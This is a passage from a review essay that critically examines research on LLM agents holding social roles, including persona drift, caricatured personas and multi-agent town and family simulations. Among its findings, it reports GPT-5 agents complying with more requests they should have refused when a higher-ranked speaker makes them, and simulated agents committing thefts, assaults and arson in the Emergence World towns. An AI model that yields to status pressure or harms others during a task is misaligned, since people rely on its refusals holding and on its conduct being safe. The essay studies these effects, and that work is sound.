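Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, got a different result. They used 14 pairs of unequal jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, with a short description of each person, and generated 576 conversations in which the two worked on a task together. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 showed the human pattern clearly, the Llama models showed it weakly, and the Qwen and Phi models didn't show it. The figures are percentages of all words spoken:

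| Speakers | "I", higher rank | "I", lower rank | "We", higher rank | "We", lower rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 4.30 | 5.60 | 2.10 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o, "Speak exactly like" (Deng and Mihalcea) | 1.11 | 1.82 | 3.09 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 (Vijjini and colleagues) | 1.66 | 2.32 | 3.66 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 (Vijjini and colleagues) | 0.77 | 1.15 | 3.71 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Vijjini and colleagues) | 2.02 | 2.08 | 4.07 | 3.91 |

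Better models may be part of the reason, but not all of it, because both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and its results still differed. Its leaders overused "I" in the groups of four, while its higher-ranking speakers used "I" slightly less than their partners in the pairs. The set-up must have made the difference, perhaps through the fuller personas, the familiar job titles or the smaller group.

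Even the models that reproduce the difference don't talk like the people in the original experiment. In all four rows of model results, "I" words are far less common and "we" words more common than in the human row. In Deng and Mihalcea's groups, pronouns of all kinds made up about 20 per cent of what people said but only 6 or 7 per cent of what GPT-4o wrote. The agents' writing may have been closer to a memo than to speech.

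Rank affected compliance as well as style. When the other speaker outranked them, GPT-5 agents complied with 7.4 per cent of the requests they should have refused, compared with 5.2 per cent when they outranked the other speaker. Vijjini and colleagues also explained the pronoun effect to GPT-5 and asked it not to show it, but the effect was still clear, so this part of the role does not seem to depend on an instruction.

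Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that models "are simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The team compared two stages of post-training in two models and found few differences. They infer that the persuasion and compliance effects come mainly from pretraining and the conversation. Running a base model would be a more direct test, but they didn't do this.

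### Stances that the prompt did not assign

An agent can also bring opinions to a role. *Evolving Collective Cognition in Human–Agent Hybrid Societies* (Zhang, Huang and Wang, 2025) simulated a neighbourhood dispute over a waste incinerator. Ten of the 30 agents were environmental advocates, ten supported economic growth and ten were neutral. In each of the experiment's four versions, a researcher joined as a new resident and argued for one side, using either facts or emotional appeals.

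When the researcher made a factual case for the environment, nine in ten neutral agents moved to the environmental side, and some supporters of growth wavered. A factual case for growth had little effect on the neutral agents or the advocates. The 2025 study concludes that the agents had "endogenous stances", meaning leanings that came from the model rather than the preset identity. But it had no control group, so the environmental case may have been more persuasive.

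*Beyond Preset Identities* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, added that comparison. It ran each version ten times with GPT-4o and measured stances from 1 (growth) to 7 (environment). With no persuasion or conversation, the neutral agents averaged 4.69, with little variation between runs, so the word "neutral" didn't keep GPT-4o at the midpoint of 4. Emotional appeals for growth lowered the average to 4.19, and factual arguments for the environment raised it to 5.70. The lean could come from the corpus, from post-training or from the demographic details in the personas, and the study had no human residents for comparison.

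The follow-up also suggests that many agents kept more of their role than a count of changed answers implies. It gives each agent a preset stance of 1, 4 or 7 and mainly measures how far answers fall from that stance on average. An advocate who answers 6 has moved a point but is still an advocate, and agents at either end of the scale can only move towards the middle. In one set of interviews after emotional appeals for growth, eight of the ten advocates went from 7 to 6. They granted that people need jobs, but still put the environment first and gave the newcomer a low trust rating, as a committed campaigner might well do.

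How well the prompt held also varied between models. Across the four kinds of persuasion, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents moved 0.13 to 0.20 points on average, GPT-4o agents 0.90 to 1.33, and Llama 3.1 8B agents about 2.

Both papers also describe a café with ten agents, including an owner, staff, regulars and tourists. The 2025 study reports that alliances based on shared opinions replaced the hierarchy. In the follow-up's count of messages sent and received, the owner fell from first place to fourth, while a waiter and a tourist who had exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps exchanged 25 messages in the last 25 steps. This is weak evidence that the assigned roles dissolved, because it comes from one run in which the researchers introduced a confrontation at step 51, and the owner could talk less without losing her role. A better test would be whether the staff still followed her orders.

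### Caricature and sameness

A persona can also follow its label more closely than real people do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of real people in large surveys. In the US General Social Survey, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent among simulated people. Adding "conservative" to the mother's prompt would therefore largely determine what she says about working mothers, though the label only weakly predicts what a real woman of that description thinks.

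Caricature doesn't affect all groups equally. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that when five models described themselves as Middle Eastern or Hispanic people, they used more words that mark out the group, and their descriptions varied less. Caricature can also affect the results of simulations. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed caricatured personas in simulated social networks and found that the instructions in the personas did more to divide the networks than the demographic labels did. Divisions in a simulated society may therefore mainly reflect how someone wrote the personas.

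Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether richer personas produce a more varied population. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. For each trait, they compared the personas described as high with those described as low, using

d = (mean of the high group − mean of the low group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

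Personality researchers regard an effect size (d) of 2 as huge. Every model that closely followed its assigned traits had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Comparing these figures with human ones is a little unfair, because the prompts told the personas which traits to have, and people get no such instructions.

Seven of the eight models that Xiao and colleagues tested gave less varied answers than people did. The researchers estimated how many independent ways similar respondents differed from one another. The figure was 14.4 for 2,058 real people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for those seven models. The eighth model scored higher than people did, but its answers mostly fell outside the human range. Adding more personas barely increased the variety. One model, which its developers had trained further on characters from literature, answered "3", the middle of the scale, 84 per cent of the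 time.

The same models showed almost no political caricature on moral dilemmas, where a persona's politics explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. Models seem to exaggerate a persona's label when the question is plainly about it and to ignore it otherwise. For example, a model playing a mother might sound implausibly devoted when asked about childcare, but answer a question about a lost wallet just as it would when playing a bachelor.

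### Drift in long conversations

A role can also weaken while its prompt is still there. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2024 experiment in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the prompt makes up less and less of the text the model attends to.

*SPASM* (2026) gives a simple measure. The experimenter asks a question about the persona before the conversation and again at turn t, and converts both answers into vectors E(A₀) and E(Aₜ) that represent their meaning. Then

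drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. This works for facts that shouldn't change, such as how many children the mother has. It works less well for her worries, since a mother whose son has fallen ill since breakfast ought to give a different answer.

Models can also drift from their default Assistant role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects, with one model playing the user and the other given no persona. The second model's internal state stayed close to the Assistant when they discussed code or writing, but moved well away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. Simulated family quarrels may cause similar drift, since they probably have more in common with therapy than with code.

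*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 recent models from ten organisations on long coding sessions. Some drifted from their persona almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the conversation with a summary didn't reliably undo the drift, but a reminder of the persona helped in every model. The models were given another model's transcript, so they may drift differently in their own sessions.

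### A thin prompt or a strong assistant

One explanation for these failures is that the prompt gives too little detail. "A 38-year-old mother of two" fits millions of women, and a model given no other information can only write a typical one. If so, more detail should help. The other explanation is that post-training makes every character more like the same assistant. In that case, detail should help much less, and a base model given the same prompt should do better.

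In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model assigned to what the participants did. Post-trained models predicted the participants' behavior less well than their base versions did in almost every comparison. The difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

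Adding the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to base or post-trained models, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. This counts against the thin-prompt explanation, at least for these kinds of details. Such details were barely relevant to many of the tasks. For example, knowing that someone has a degree hardly helps predict whether she will accept "bunkpunk" as an English word. But the result was the same in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

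Much longer prompts don't remove the problem either. For *Human Simulacra*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2025) wrote life stories averaging nearly 12,000 words for 11 invented people, including their family backgrounds. The best model scored 88 per cent on questions about the character it played, such as her opinion of her father. When human judges assessed how the characters said they would act in everyday situations, the best score was 77.75 per cent, even with extra software for memory and emotion. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the first test largely measures reading comprehension, which added detail helps most.

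Post-training doesn't always make a model worse at imitating people, however. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025), the post-trained Llama 3 8B scored 0.65 for accuracy in keeping to its persona and the base model scored 0.41, partly because base models are worse at following instructions. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on human choices in experiments. It predicted people's behavior better than the model it started from, even on new tasks. Further training can evidently make a model more human-like if the training examples are records of what people did.

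The two explanations therefore seem to apply to different failures. If an agent forgets that it has two children, switching to a base model would probably make the problem worse. Adding detail to personas is unlikely to be enough to stop all the mothers in a simulation from sounding alike, since the personas in *The Chameleon's Limit* had 26 attributes and still clustered. Kang and colleagues found that base models continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than their post-trained versions did. The researchers kept most of that variety by having a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model choose one. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) similarly distinguishes emulating people's opinions from estimating how those opinions are distributed, and reviews earlier work in which models described the distribution more accurately than they reproduced it.

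An experiment on family roles that has yet to be run would give a base model and its post-trained version the same persona of a mother, once in a single line and once with a full life story. It would resend the prompt on every turn, so that a missing persona file couldn't explain a lapse in the role. The simulation would also need to include her child, Leo. If the life story leads both versions to get up for him at night, each in its own way, the short prompt was the problem. If the post-trained mothers all respond with the same patient paragraph about fevers, whatever their life stories, the model is still responding as an assistant.

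## Simulations that give agents relatives

In some simulated towns and households, an agent's relatives are also agents. The designers assign these family ties in advance. It is less clear how much of the relatives' behaviour towards each other also comes from the designers.

### Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early example, a simulated town called Smallville with 25 agents. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but later simulations have reused much of the design.

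Each agent began with a one-paragraph description, which the software split into separate memories. According to *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, these descriptions included a name, age, job, family, interests and a few habits. John Lin's description makes him a pharmacy shopkeeper with a wife, Mei, who is a college professor, and a son, Eddy, who studies music theory. It includes the words "John Lin loves his family very much", names a colleague at the shop and describes how well John knows each neighbour.

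From then on, the software recorded everything an agent did or saw. Before each decision it gave every memory a score and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each part ran from 0 to 1. Recency fell with every hour since the software last retrieved the memory, the model rated importance, and relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the software also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent events and stored them as memories called reflections. The model planned each day in broad blocks, divided them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and changed the plan in response to events.

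In one scene, John sees Eddy walking in the garden. The software prompts the model to decide whether John should react, and the prompt includes the facts that Eddy is his son, is composing music for a class and likes to walk while thinking about music. The model generates a suggestion that John ask about the composition, and he does. Nobody had instructed John to take an interest in his son's homework, so this fatherly behaviour came partly from the model. But the prompt had supplied the family relationship, the homework and the affection, and a helpful assistant might well ask the same question of someone who wasn't a relative.

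Park and colleagues ran the simulated town for two days. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222 out of a possible 300. News of a Valentine's Day party spread from one agent to thirteen, and five of the twelve invited agents came. The agents made new acquaintances and gathered for a party, but their starting descriptions already included the marriages, the jobs and even one guest's crush on another.

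The agents' manners sometimes didn't suit their assigned roles. Mei often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended their conversations with "It was good talking to you as always." Park and colleagues suspect that post-training caused this. They had 100 people rank the agents' answers by believability, but did not compare the town's families with real ones.

### Two clans and six outsiders

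*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with relatives and a few basic rules develop, without further instruction, a social order that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China and called differential order. Each person stands at the centre of a set of circles, with close kin in the inner ones and acquaintances and strangers further out. Obligation, trust and cooperation weaken with distance from the centre.

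Ji and colleagues argue that differential order, often treated as specifically Chinese, could arise wherever people have kinship, share goods without prices and lack a central authority. Anthropologists have documented these conditions on several continents.

Their simulation has 18 agents: two clans of six and six outsiders without kin. Each run lasts 30 rounds, and the main experiments use DeepSeek-V3, with five runs per condition. The agents produce three goods, and each agent wants them in its own fixed proportions. An agent's benefit in a round is

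u = min(R₁/p₁, R₂/p₂, R₃/p₃)

where R is the amount of each good it holds and p is how strongly it wants that good. Plenty of two goods is therefore worthless without the third. In the "symmetric" condition, all agents start equally skilled at producing each good. In the "complementary" condition, each clan is better at producing a different good and the outsiders are better at the third, so the groups need one another more.

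A round has four phases:

1. **Grouping.** The software divides the agents into communities according to how close they feel to one another.
2. **Discussion.** In two rounds of talk, the members of a community may make short speeches. Each member states a plan for its own work and may propose plans for up to three others.
3. **Work.** Each agent decides how to divide its labour. Nobody has to accept a proposal.
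4. **Sharing and reassessment.** Each community pools its goods and distributes them according to what members want, regardless of who produced them. The agents then update their opinions of one another.

The reassessment includes the emotion, ethics and identity steps. In the emotion step, the model rates each action the agent observed on five scales, such as how much it helped or harmed the agent and how much respect it showed. In the ethics step, it makes a moral judgement of each other agent's conduct and chooses between praising it, condemning it and wanting to correct it. In the identity step, it revises a closeness score from 1 to 5 for every other member of the community, and these scores are used in the next grouping. Finally, it writes down the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions for the next round.

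The clans are families in a very limited sense. The published prompts tell an agent whether it belongs to a family, but mention no parents, spouses, children or ages. The study can therefore show whether agents favour their own clan, but not whether any of them behaves like a mother or an uncle.

### Specialisation and authority

Ji and colleagues report that a stable division of labour emerged. They base this on a "lock-in" score, which reached 0.972 in the symmetric condition and 0.985 in the complementary one, out of a maximum of 1. They define the score in two ways, and a high score under either definition does not establish that agents specialised.

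The paper's formula compares the goods an agent wants with the goods it is skilled at producing. A high score would then mean that agents had become good at supplying their own wants, which is nearly the opposite of a division of labour. The paper's explanation instead says that the score compares an agent's work with its skills. But skills grow with practice, so they come to match whatever the agent keeps doing. An agent that starts with equal skills and always divides its time equally among the three goods scores a perfect 1 without specialising, so a high score shows steady habits, which is a weaker result than specialisation.

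The study measures an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final decisions match the plans that agent proposed for them. In both conditions, the agents who made the most proposals had the most authority. With other factors held constant, an agent one standard deviation above average in proposals was 0.82 standard deviations above average in authority in the symmetric condition and 0.78 in the complementary condition. How elaborately an agent spoke and how much it had gained made no clear difference to its authority.

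Some of this link is built into the measure, because an agent that proposes nothing to others automatically has an authority of zero. The measure also counts a proposal as successful even if the other agent would have chosen the same work without it. A more convincing test would compare the decisions of agents that received a proposal with those of similar agents that did not.

Family ties appeared to affect authority in the symmetric condition. Clan members who felt closer to their community had more authority, while outsiders who felt closer had less. The two slopes differed by 0.603 standard deviations. Adjusting for the number of proposals each agent made reduced the difference to 0.114, which could easily be due to chance. The complementary condition showed no such difference even before that adjustment. Ji and colleagues conclude that clan membership matters less for authority when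 groups have different skills.

The researchers also describe roles that neither the prompts nor the rules assigned. "Hawks" set the agenda and put family first, "doves" smooth relations between groups, and "elders" wait until others have talked and then offer a plan that many accept. The elder is close to a figure in Fei's account. But the researchers chose the labels themselves, and their evidence is a handful of selected quotations, which don't show that any agent kept such a role or that others expected it to.

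In the symmetric condition, the first clan had the highest average total benefit, at 51.0, while the second clan (42.4) did no better than the outsiders (42.9). Having relatives evidently didn't help the second clan economically.

### Who makes plans for whom

The main evidence for differential order is the pattern of proposals. In the symmetric condition, 34.2 per cent of proposals were between members of the same clan, 34.3 per cent were between clan members and outsiders, and 6.9 per cent were between members of the two clans. To interpret these shares, we need to know how many opportunities there were for each kind of proposal.

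The 18 agents form 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs of proposer and recipient. Of these, 60 (20 per cent) are within a clan, 72 (24 per cent) are between the two clans, and 144 (47 per cent) join a clan member and an outsider.

The 34.3 per cent figure appears to include only proposals from family members to outsiders. In the main text, Ji and colleagues use it for "family–proself" proposals, "proself" being their name for the outsiders, but an appendix attaches it to an arrow pointing from family to outsider. If it covered both directions, the remaining 24.6 per cent of proposals would all be from outsiders to other outsiders. Outsiders make up only 30 pairs, so they would be the most clannish group, yet Ji and colleagues describe them as having no bloc of their own.

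The percentages also seem to leave out the plans that agents made for themselves. Each agent states its own plan twice a round, making 1,080 plans per run. If, as reported, these are 56 per cent of all proposals, another 850 or so were for other agents. The 59 proposals reported between clans are about 7 per cent of those 850, but about 3 per cent of all proposals.

With proposals counted in one direction and self-proposals left out, the comparison looks like this:

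| Proposals | Share of proposals | Ordered pairs | Share of pairs | Rate per pair (within clan = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a clan | 34.2% | 60 | 19.6% | 1.00 |
| From a clan to outsiders | 34.3% | 72 | 23.5% | 0.84 |
| From one clan to the other | 6.9% | 72 | 23.5% | 0.17 |
| From outsiders to anyone | 24.6% | 102 | 33.3% | 0.42 |

Clan members were about six times as likely to make a plan for a given relative as for a given member of the other clan, but they made plans for outsiders almost as often as for relatives. Kinship distance alone doesn't explain this pattern, because outsiders and members of the other clan are equally unrelated to them. The two clans seem to avoid each other and compete for outsiders.

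Even this comparison wrongly assumes that every agent could address every other. Agents could make proposals only within their community, which the software formed from closeness scores. For each pair of agents, the probability of a link was 0.1 × (average closeness − 1) plus a random amount between 0 and 0.3. This probability averaged 0.55 for two agents who gave each other a 5 and 0.15 for two who gave each other a 1. The software then identified clusters in the resulting network, giving more weight to links between close agents.

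Suppose that in one round each clan ends up in its own community with three of the outsiders. If all the agents then choose recipients at random, 42 per cent of proposals will be within a clan, 25 per cent will go from clans to outsiders, and none will go between clans. The agents would appear to favour their kin even though they ignored kinship when choosing recipients. Ji and colleagues could calculate a fairer baseline from their records by counting only the pairs who shared a community in each round.

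The starting closeness scores matter for the same reason. The paper lists them among the conditions set in advance but doesn't give their values, though according to a note to one table, relatives "already start at elevated" levels. Another listed condition is a "kinship protection floor", which the paper doesn't define. The name suggests a minimum below which closeness between relatives can't fall. If so, relatives started out close and the rules kept them close regardless of how they treated one another.

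### Removing parts and changing models

Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' reasoning to see what the pattern depended on. In the most drastic version, they removed the emotion, ethics and identity steps and kept only beliefs, desires and intentions. Agents still knew which family they belonged to. In the symmetric condition with DeepSeek-V3, this had the following effects:

| Measure | Full agent | Beliefs, desires and intentions only |
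|---|---|---|
| Lock-in score | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| Proposals that agents made for themselves | 56% | 86% |
| Proposals from one clan to the other | 59 | 1 |
| Average authority over others | 0.186 | 0.056 |

The lock-in score barely changed, so whatever it measures doesn't depend on the social reasoning. Agents became much more absorbed in their own plans, and authority over others fell by 70 per cent. Ji and colleagues describe this as a collapse of relational structure. However, proposals between clans fell far more steeply than proposals to other agents in general, so the boundary between the two families, if anything, became sharper. The social reasoning may have made agents more sociable rather than more loyal to kin. It is also unclear how the software formed communities without closeness scores.

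Ji and colleagues' tests, which removed one step at a time, only partly support their claim that emotion and ethics affect closeness separately, so that removing either leaves the other's effect intact. Without the emotion step, the ethics step still influenced closeness in all three models they tested. But without the ethics step, the effect of emotion shrank from 0.748 to 0.170 in DeepSeek-V3 and was no longer statistically significant. It changed sign in GPT-4o-mini and disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

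The other two models help check whether the pattern is specific to DeepSeek-V3. With Gemini, 10.3 per cent of proposals were between clans, so the families again mostly kept apart. The tables give GPT-4o-mini the same figures as DeepSeek on many measures, including 59 proposals between clans. Two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so a copying error seems more plausible. Separate graphs for GPT-4o-mini do show a similar pattern, with somewhat weaker attention to outsiders.

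Some of the other findings vary between models or between tables. Fei's theory predicts that agents with close ties will keep working for their community even when the work no longer benefits them. The main text reports this effect for DeepSeek-V3, but in the model comparison it appears only in GPT-4o-mini and is described as negative or absent in the other two models. The link between family, closeness and authority is 0.603 in the main analysis of DeepSeek-V3, but 0.070 and not significant in the table comparing models.

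### How much of the order emerged

In this study, the designers created the families. They assigned every agent to a clan or to none, and reminded it of its family when it judged others, proposed plans and chose its work. They also made relatives closer to each other from the start, and grouped agents by closeness before they could talk. Under these rules, even agents with no views about kinship would come close to a pattern of cooperation within families.

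The model's training text almost certainly contains novels about feuding clans and proverbs such as "blood is thicker than water", and probably discussions of Fei's book. An agent told that it belongs to one of two families therefore has a familiar story to follow, which could explain why clan members were so much cooler towards the other clan than towards outsiders.

Ji and colleagues reply that they gave the agents no cultural rules. No part of the software mentions Fei's theory, Confucian ethics or *guanxi*, the Chinese term for personal ties that carry obligations. They regard kinship and sharing as conditions found in many societies, and count only what agents did under those conditions as emergent. They also point out that changing the skills or the reasoning steps changed the outcome, which would be surprising if the model were reproducing a fixed script about Chinese villages. They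 do not think that training models to be agreeable can explain why agents shunned another family.

This reply answers the crudest objection, since the designers didn't write the proposal shares into the rules and the results did respond to changes in the set-up. But a model drawing on its training text would also respond to changes, because human writing describes how people behave in many conditions. In their reply, Ji and colleagues also mistakenly claim that the groups' ranking reversed when the skills changed. Their averages show the same order in both conditions, with the first clan ahead, then the outsiders, then the second clan. The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot fully exclude training-data priors".

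Distinguishing recall from interaction in general requires a wider range of tests, but two changes to this simulation would help a lot. The first would start every pair of agents at the same closeness and remove the protection floor. If relatives still drew together, their higher starting closeness wasn't the cause. The second would keep the starting scores but replace the word "family" with a neutral label such as "group 1". If the pattern stayed the same, it would depend little on what the model has read about kin and would probably come from the scores and the grouping rule.

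For now, the study is evidence that agents with assigned kin cooperate along kinship lines when the simulation groups them by closeness. The warmth towards outsiders is more interesting because no published rule requires it, but without the starting scores we can't tell whether it was also an input.

### Households and couples checked against real people

Other researchers give agents relatives to predict what real families will do, so these simulations can be compared with real families, unlike Smallville or the two clans. *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) turns survey records of American households into agents that play the mother, father, child or other members. The agents negotiate how many trips the household makes in a day or whether it moves house.

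The software first converts each person's survey answers into a first-person description. The model then adds the person's attitudes, obligations to the family and practical limits, such as a shared car. Limits take priority over obligations, which take priority over wishes. The members make proposals independently, then discuss them for up to five rounds. A moderator, which is also a language model, rejects statements that contradict a member's description or ignore the household's limits. If the members don't agree, the software takes the median of their numbers or a majority vote.

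Sun and colleagues compared the results with two travel surveys and with a long-running panel study that recorded which households moved between 2021 and 2023. For households held back from training, the predicted number of trips in the national survey was off by 2.38 on average, compared with 3.07 for the best conventional statistical model. For house moves, the negotiating agents were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for always predicting that a household would stay.

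These are good predictions, but the family conversation contributed little to them. In the other travel survey, from the Puget Sound region around Seattle, Sun and colleagues added the parts of the system one by one:

| Version of the system | Average error in trips |
|---|---|
| Separate proposals, no further training | 3.70 |
| Separate proposals after further training | 3.10 |
| Negotiation between members added | 3.05 |
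| Moderator added | 2.59 |
| Further training on the best negotiations | 1.99 |

Letting the members negotiate reduced the error by only 0.05 trips. The moderator and the final round of training, which favoured negotiations that ended near the real number of trips, reduced it much more. A conventional statistical model had an error of 2.75, and the negotiating family did worse than that until the moderator was added. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested outcomes and the consistency of the personas, and leave bargaining for later work. The simulated family may therefore reach the right number of trips through arguments that a real family would not have.

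*Negotiating Comfort* (Rende, Yilmaz and Ulusoy, 2025) simulates families in a block of 34 flats who agree on the heating each day. The program created each family by attaching up to four random people to the flat's representative. Because these families don't correspond to real households, no survey could show what temperature they should have chosen.

*RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates couples. It uses questionnaires from real partners to create pairs of agents, then puts them through turning points such as a quarrel, a relocation or a talk about becoming exclusive. At each one, a controlling model narrates the scene, offers one partner three or four possible actions, and afterwards estimates the couple's commitment. The researchers compared the simulations with what had happened to the real couples two years later.

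For 101 couples, predictions based on the simulated scenes were right 64.4 per cent of the time about whether the relationship had lasted. Predictions from the two personas alone were right 48.5 per cent, no better than chance. The gain of 15.8 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 29.3, so it could be quite small. Some of the gain may come from taking the most common answer across five simulations.

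A coin toss may be too easy a standard. If 70 of the 101 couples had stayed together, for example, predicting that every couple would last would have been right 69 per cent of the time, more often than the simulation was. The reported results don't include the number of couples who actually stayed together. The questionnaires came from a study of substance use, so they contained limited information about the relationships. The simulation also leaves out most pressures from work, money, health and relatives.

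Yue and colleagues propose a check that addresses roles more directly. They would show real partners the same scene and options as the agents, then compare their choices and reasons. The same method could test a simulated mother by asking real mothers what they did the last time a child was ill the night before a deadline.

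## Simulations that leave agents to find their own roles

The clans in the differential order study had families from the start. Other simulations assign no relatives, and some assign no jobs either, so any role that appears may be one that nobody assigned. How likely this is depends on the rest of the prompt, because a shared goal for the village, a list of relationship labels or an instruction to flirt can introduce a role without saying who should fill it.

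### Thirty villagers with one personality

Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Project Sid*, put agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and build. The work used GPT-4o, which is now well behind current models. To study occupations, the researchers ran three 20-minute simulations, each with 30 agents that began in the same village. The agents' memories included the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave with ore and the town hall. They shared the goal of surviving and creating an efficient community, but no prompt gave any of them an occupation.

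Every 5 to 10 seconds, the software prompted the model for a subgoal that served the village. The prompt included a summary of what the other agents were doing. Afterwards, GPT-4o inferred an occupation from each set of five subgoals an agent had produced. It classified agents as farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept much the same occupation throughout.

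The agents' actions matched these labels. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, guards crafted fences, and artists mostly picked flowers. GPT-4o had inferred the occupations from the agents' plans, so this match is evidence that the plans affected their behaviour.

When the researchers removed the part of the software that keeps track of other agents, the occupations became more alike and no longer lasted. They measured the variety with entropy,

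H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents in occupation i. With logarithms to base 2, a village of 30 farmers has an entropy of 0, and a village divided equally among six occupations has an entropy of about 2.6. The result makes sense. Thirty agents with the same prompt and no knowledge of each other have little reason to make different choices, while an agent that can see ten farmers may well decide to go mining.

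The occupations also depended on the goal. Scouts and strategists appeared when the goal was to create a military society, and curators and collectors appeared when it was to create an artistic village. Ahn and colleagues never removed the goal, so we don't know whether agents without one would have specialised at all.

The prompts also gave every agent the same two traits, a preference for working alone and a habit of telling others what it was doing. The first encourages agents to work separately, and the second makes it easy to see what work is taken. The subgoal prompt included an instruction to "Keep the same subgoal" unless the agent had none or had accomplished it. A farmer whose subgoal is a stable food supply never finishes, so some of the persistence came from this instruction. But the agents that couldn't track others changed occupations, and they probably had the same instruction.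 If they did, it wasn't enough by itself to keep agents in their roles.

The number of occupations depends partly on which labels the classifier chooses. GPT-4o classified one agent as an engineer because the agent planned to automate a farm, but the researchers acknowledge that "farmer" would also have been correct.

The runs were also short. In a longer experiment, four hours covered 12 days of game time, so a 20-minute run lasts one Minecraft day. An agent that farms for that day has found a task, but the occupation labels can't show whether it has a role in the fuller sense, with other agents relying on it for food or complaining when it goes exploring instead.

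### Five towns, four models

Unlike *Project Sid*, which gave every agent the same description, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave its ten agents different descriptions and varied the model. The researchers' company, Emergence AI, ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. In each of four towns, all ten agents used a single model. The fifth town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents.

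The agents began with names, personality traits and jobs such as risk researcher, conflict mediator and "community anchor", and the prompt described the job as a major part of the agent's identity. Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements to the others and winning their votes. They could also give credits away or steal them.

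Agents recorded their relationships by choosing from 20 labels, including collaborator, rival, best friend and romantic partner. If two agents labeled each other, that counted as two relationships, so ten agents could declare up to 90. The crime figures below, which count punches, thefts and arson, come from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The Grok town ended too early for a useful comparison of relationships.

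| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Relationships declared, of 90 | Labels used, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 43 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (within about 4 days) | 183 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 34 | 12 |

Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and says the general outcome was consistent, but it reports the numbers from only one run of each. The crimes that Akkil and colleagues list for each agent in the mixed town add up to 237, but they give the total as 352. They also count 28 fires started by an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. The differences between the towns are too large for errors of this size to explain, but the exact figures aren't very reliable.

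The prompts were the same in every town, so differences between the towns must come from the models or from chance. The crime was partly prompted, though. The intelligence specialist's job description included "Take what you can", and the conflict mediator's recommended physical confrontations. All the agents were also told that punching or intimidating others would raise their influence, one of the needs they had to maintain, but were reminded that violence was a crime.

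Agents with the same job could behave very differently. Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions in the Grok town and 0.07 per cent in the mixed town, where it ran on Claude. Its neighbours also differed, so the model may not be the only reason for the gap.

Akkil and colleagues measure the variety of relationships with

D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of declared relationships with label i. D is the probability that two declarations, drawn at random with replacement, have different labels. It was 0.65 in the Claude town, 0.68 in the Gemini town and 0.81 in the mixed town. The mixed town may have had a richer social life, but four models that each favoured a few different labels would produce the same result. And since the designers wrote the list, a high score shows that agents used more of the available labels, which is different from inventing new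 kinds of relationship.

Some behaviour that looked spontaneous was close to an assigned job. Lovely, a Claude agent in the mixed town, built a five-column monument to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues present it as an example of constructive behaviour that short tests would miss. Lovely chose to build a monument, but the designers had made it the community anchor and prompted it to preserve shared history and create rituals.

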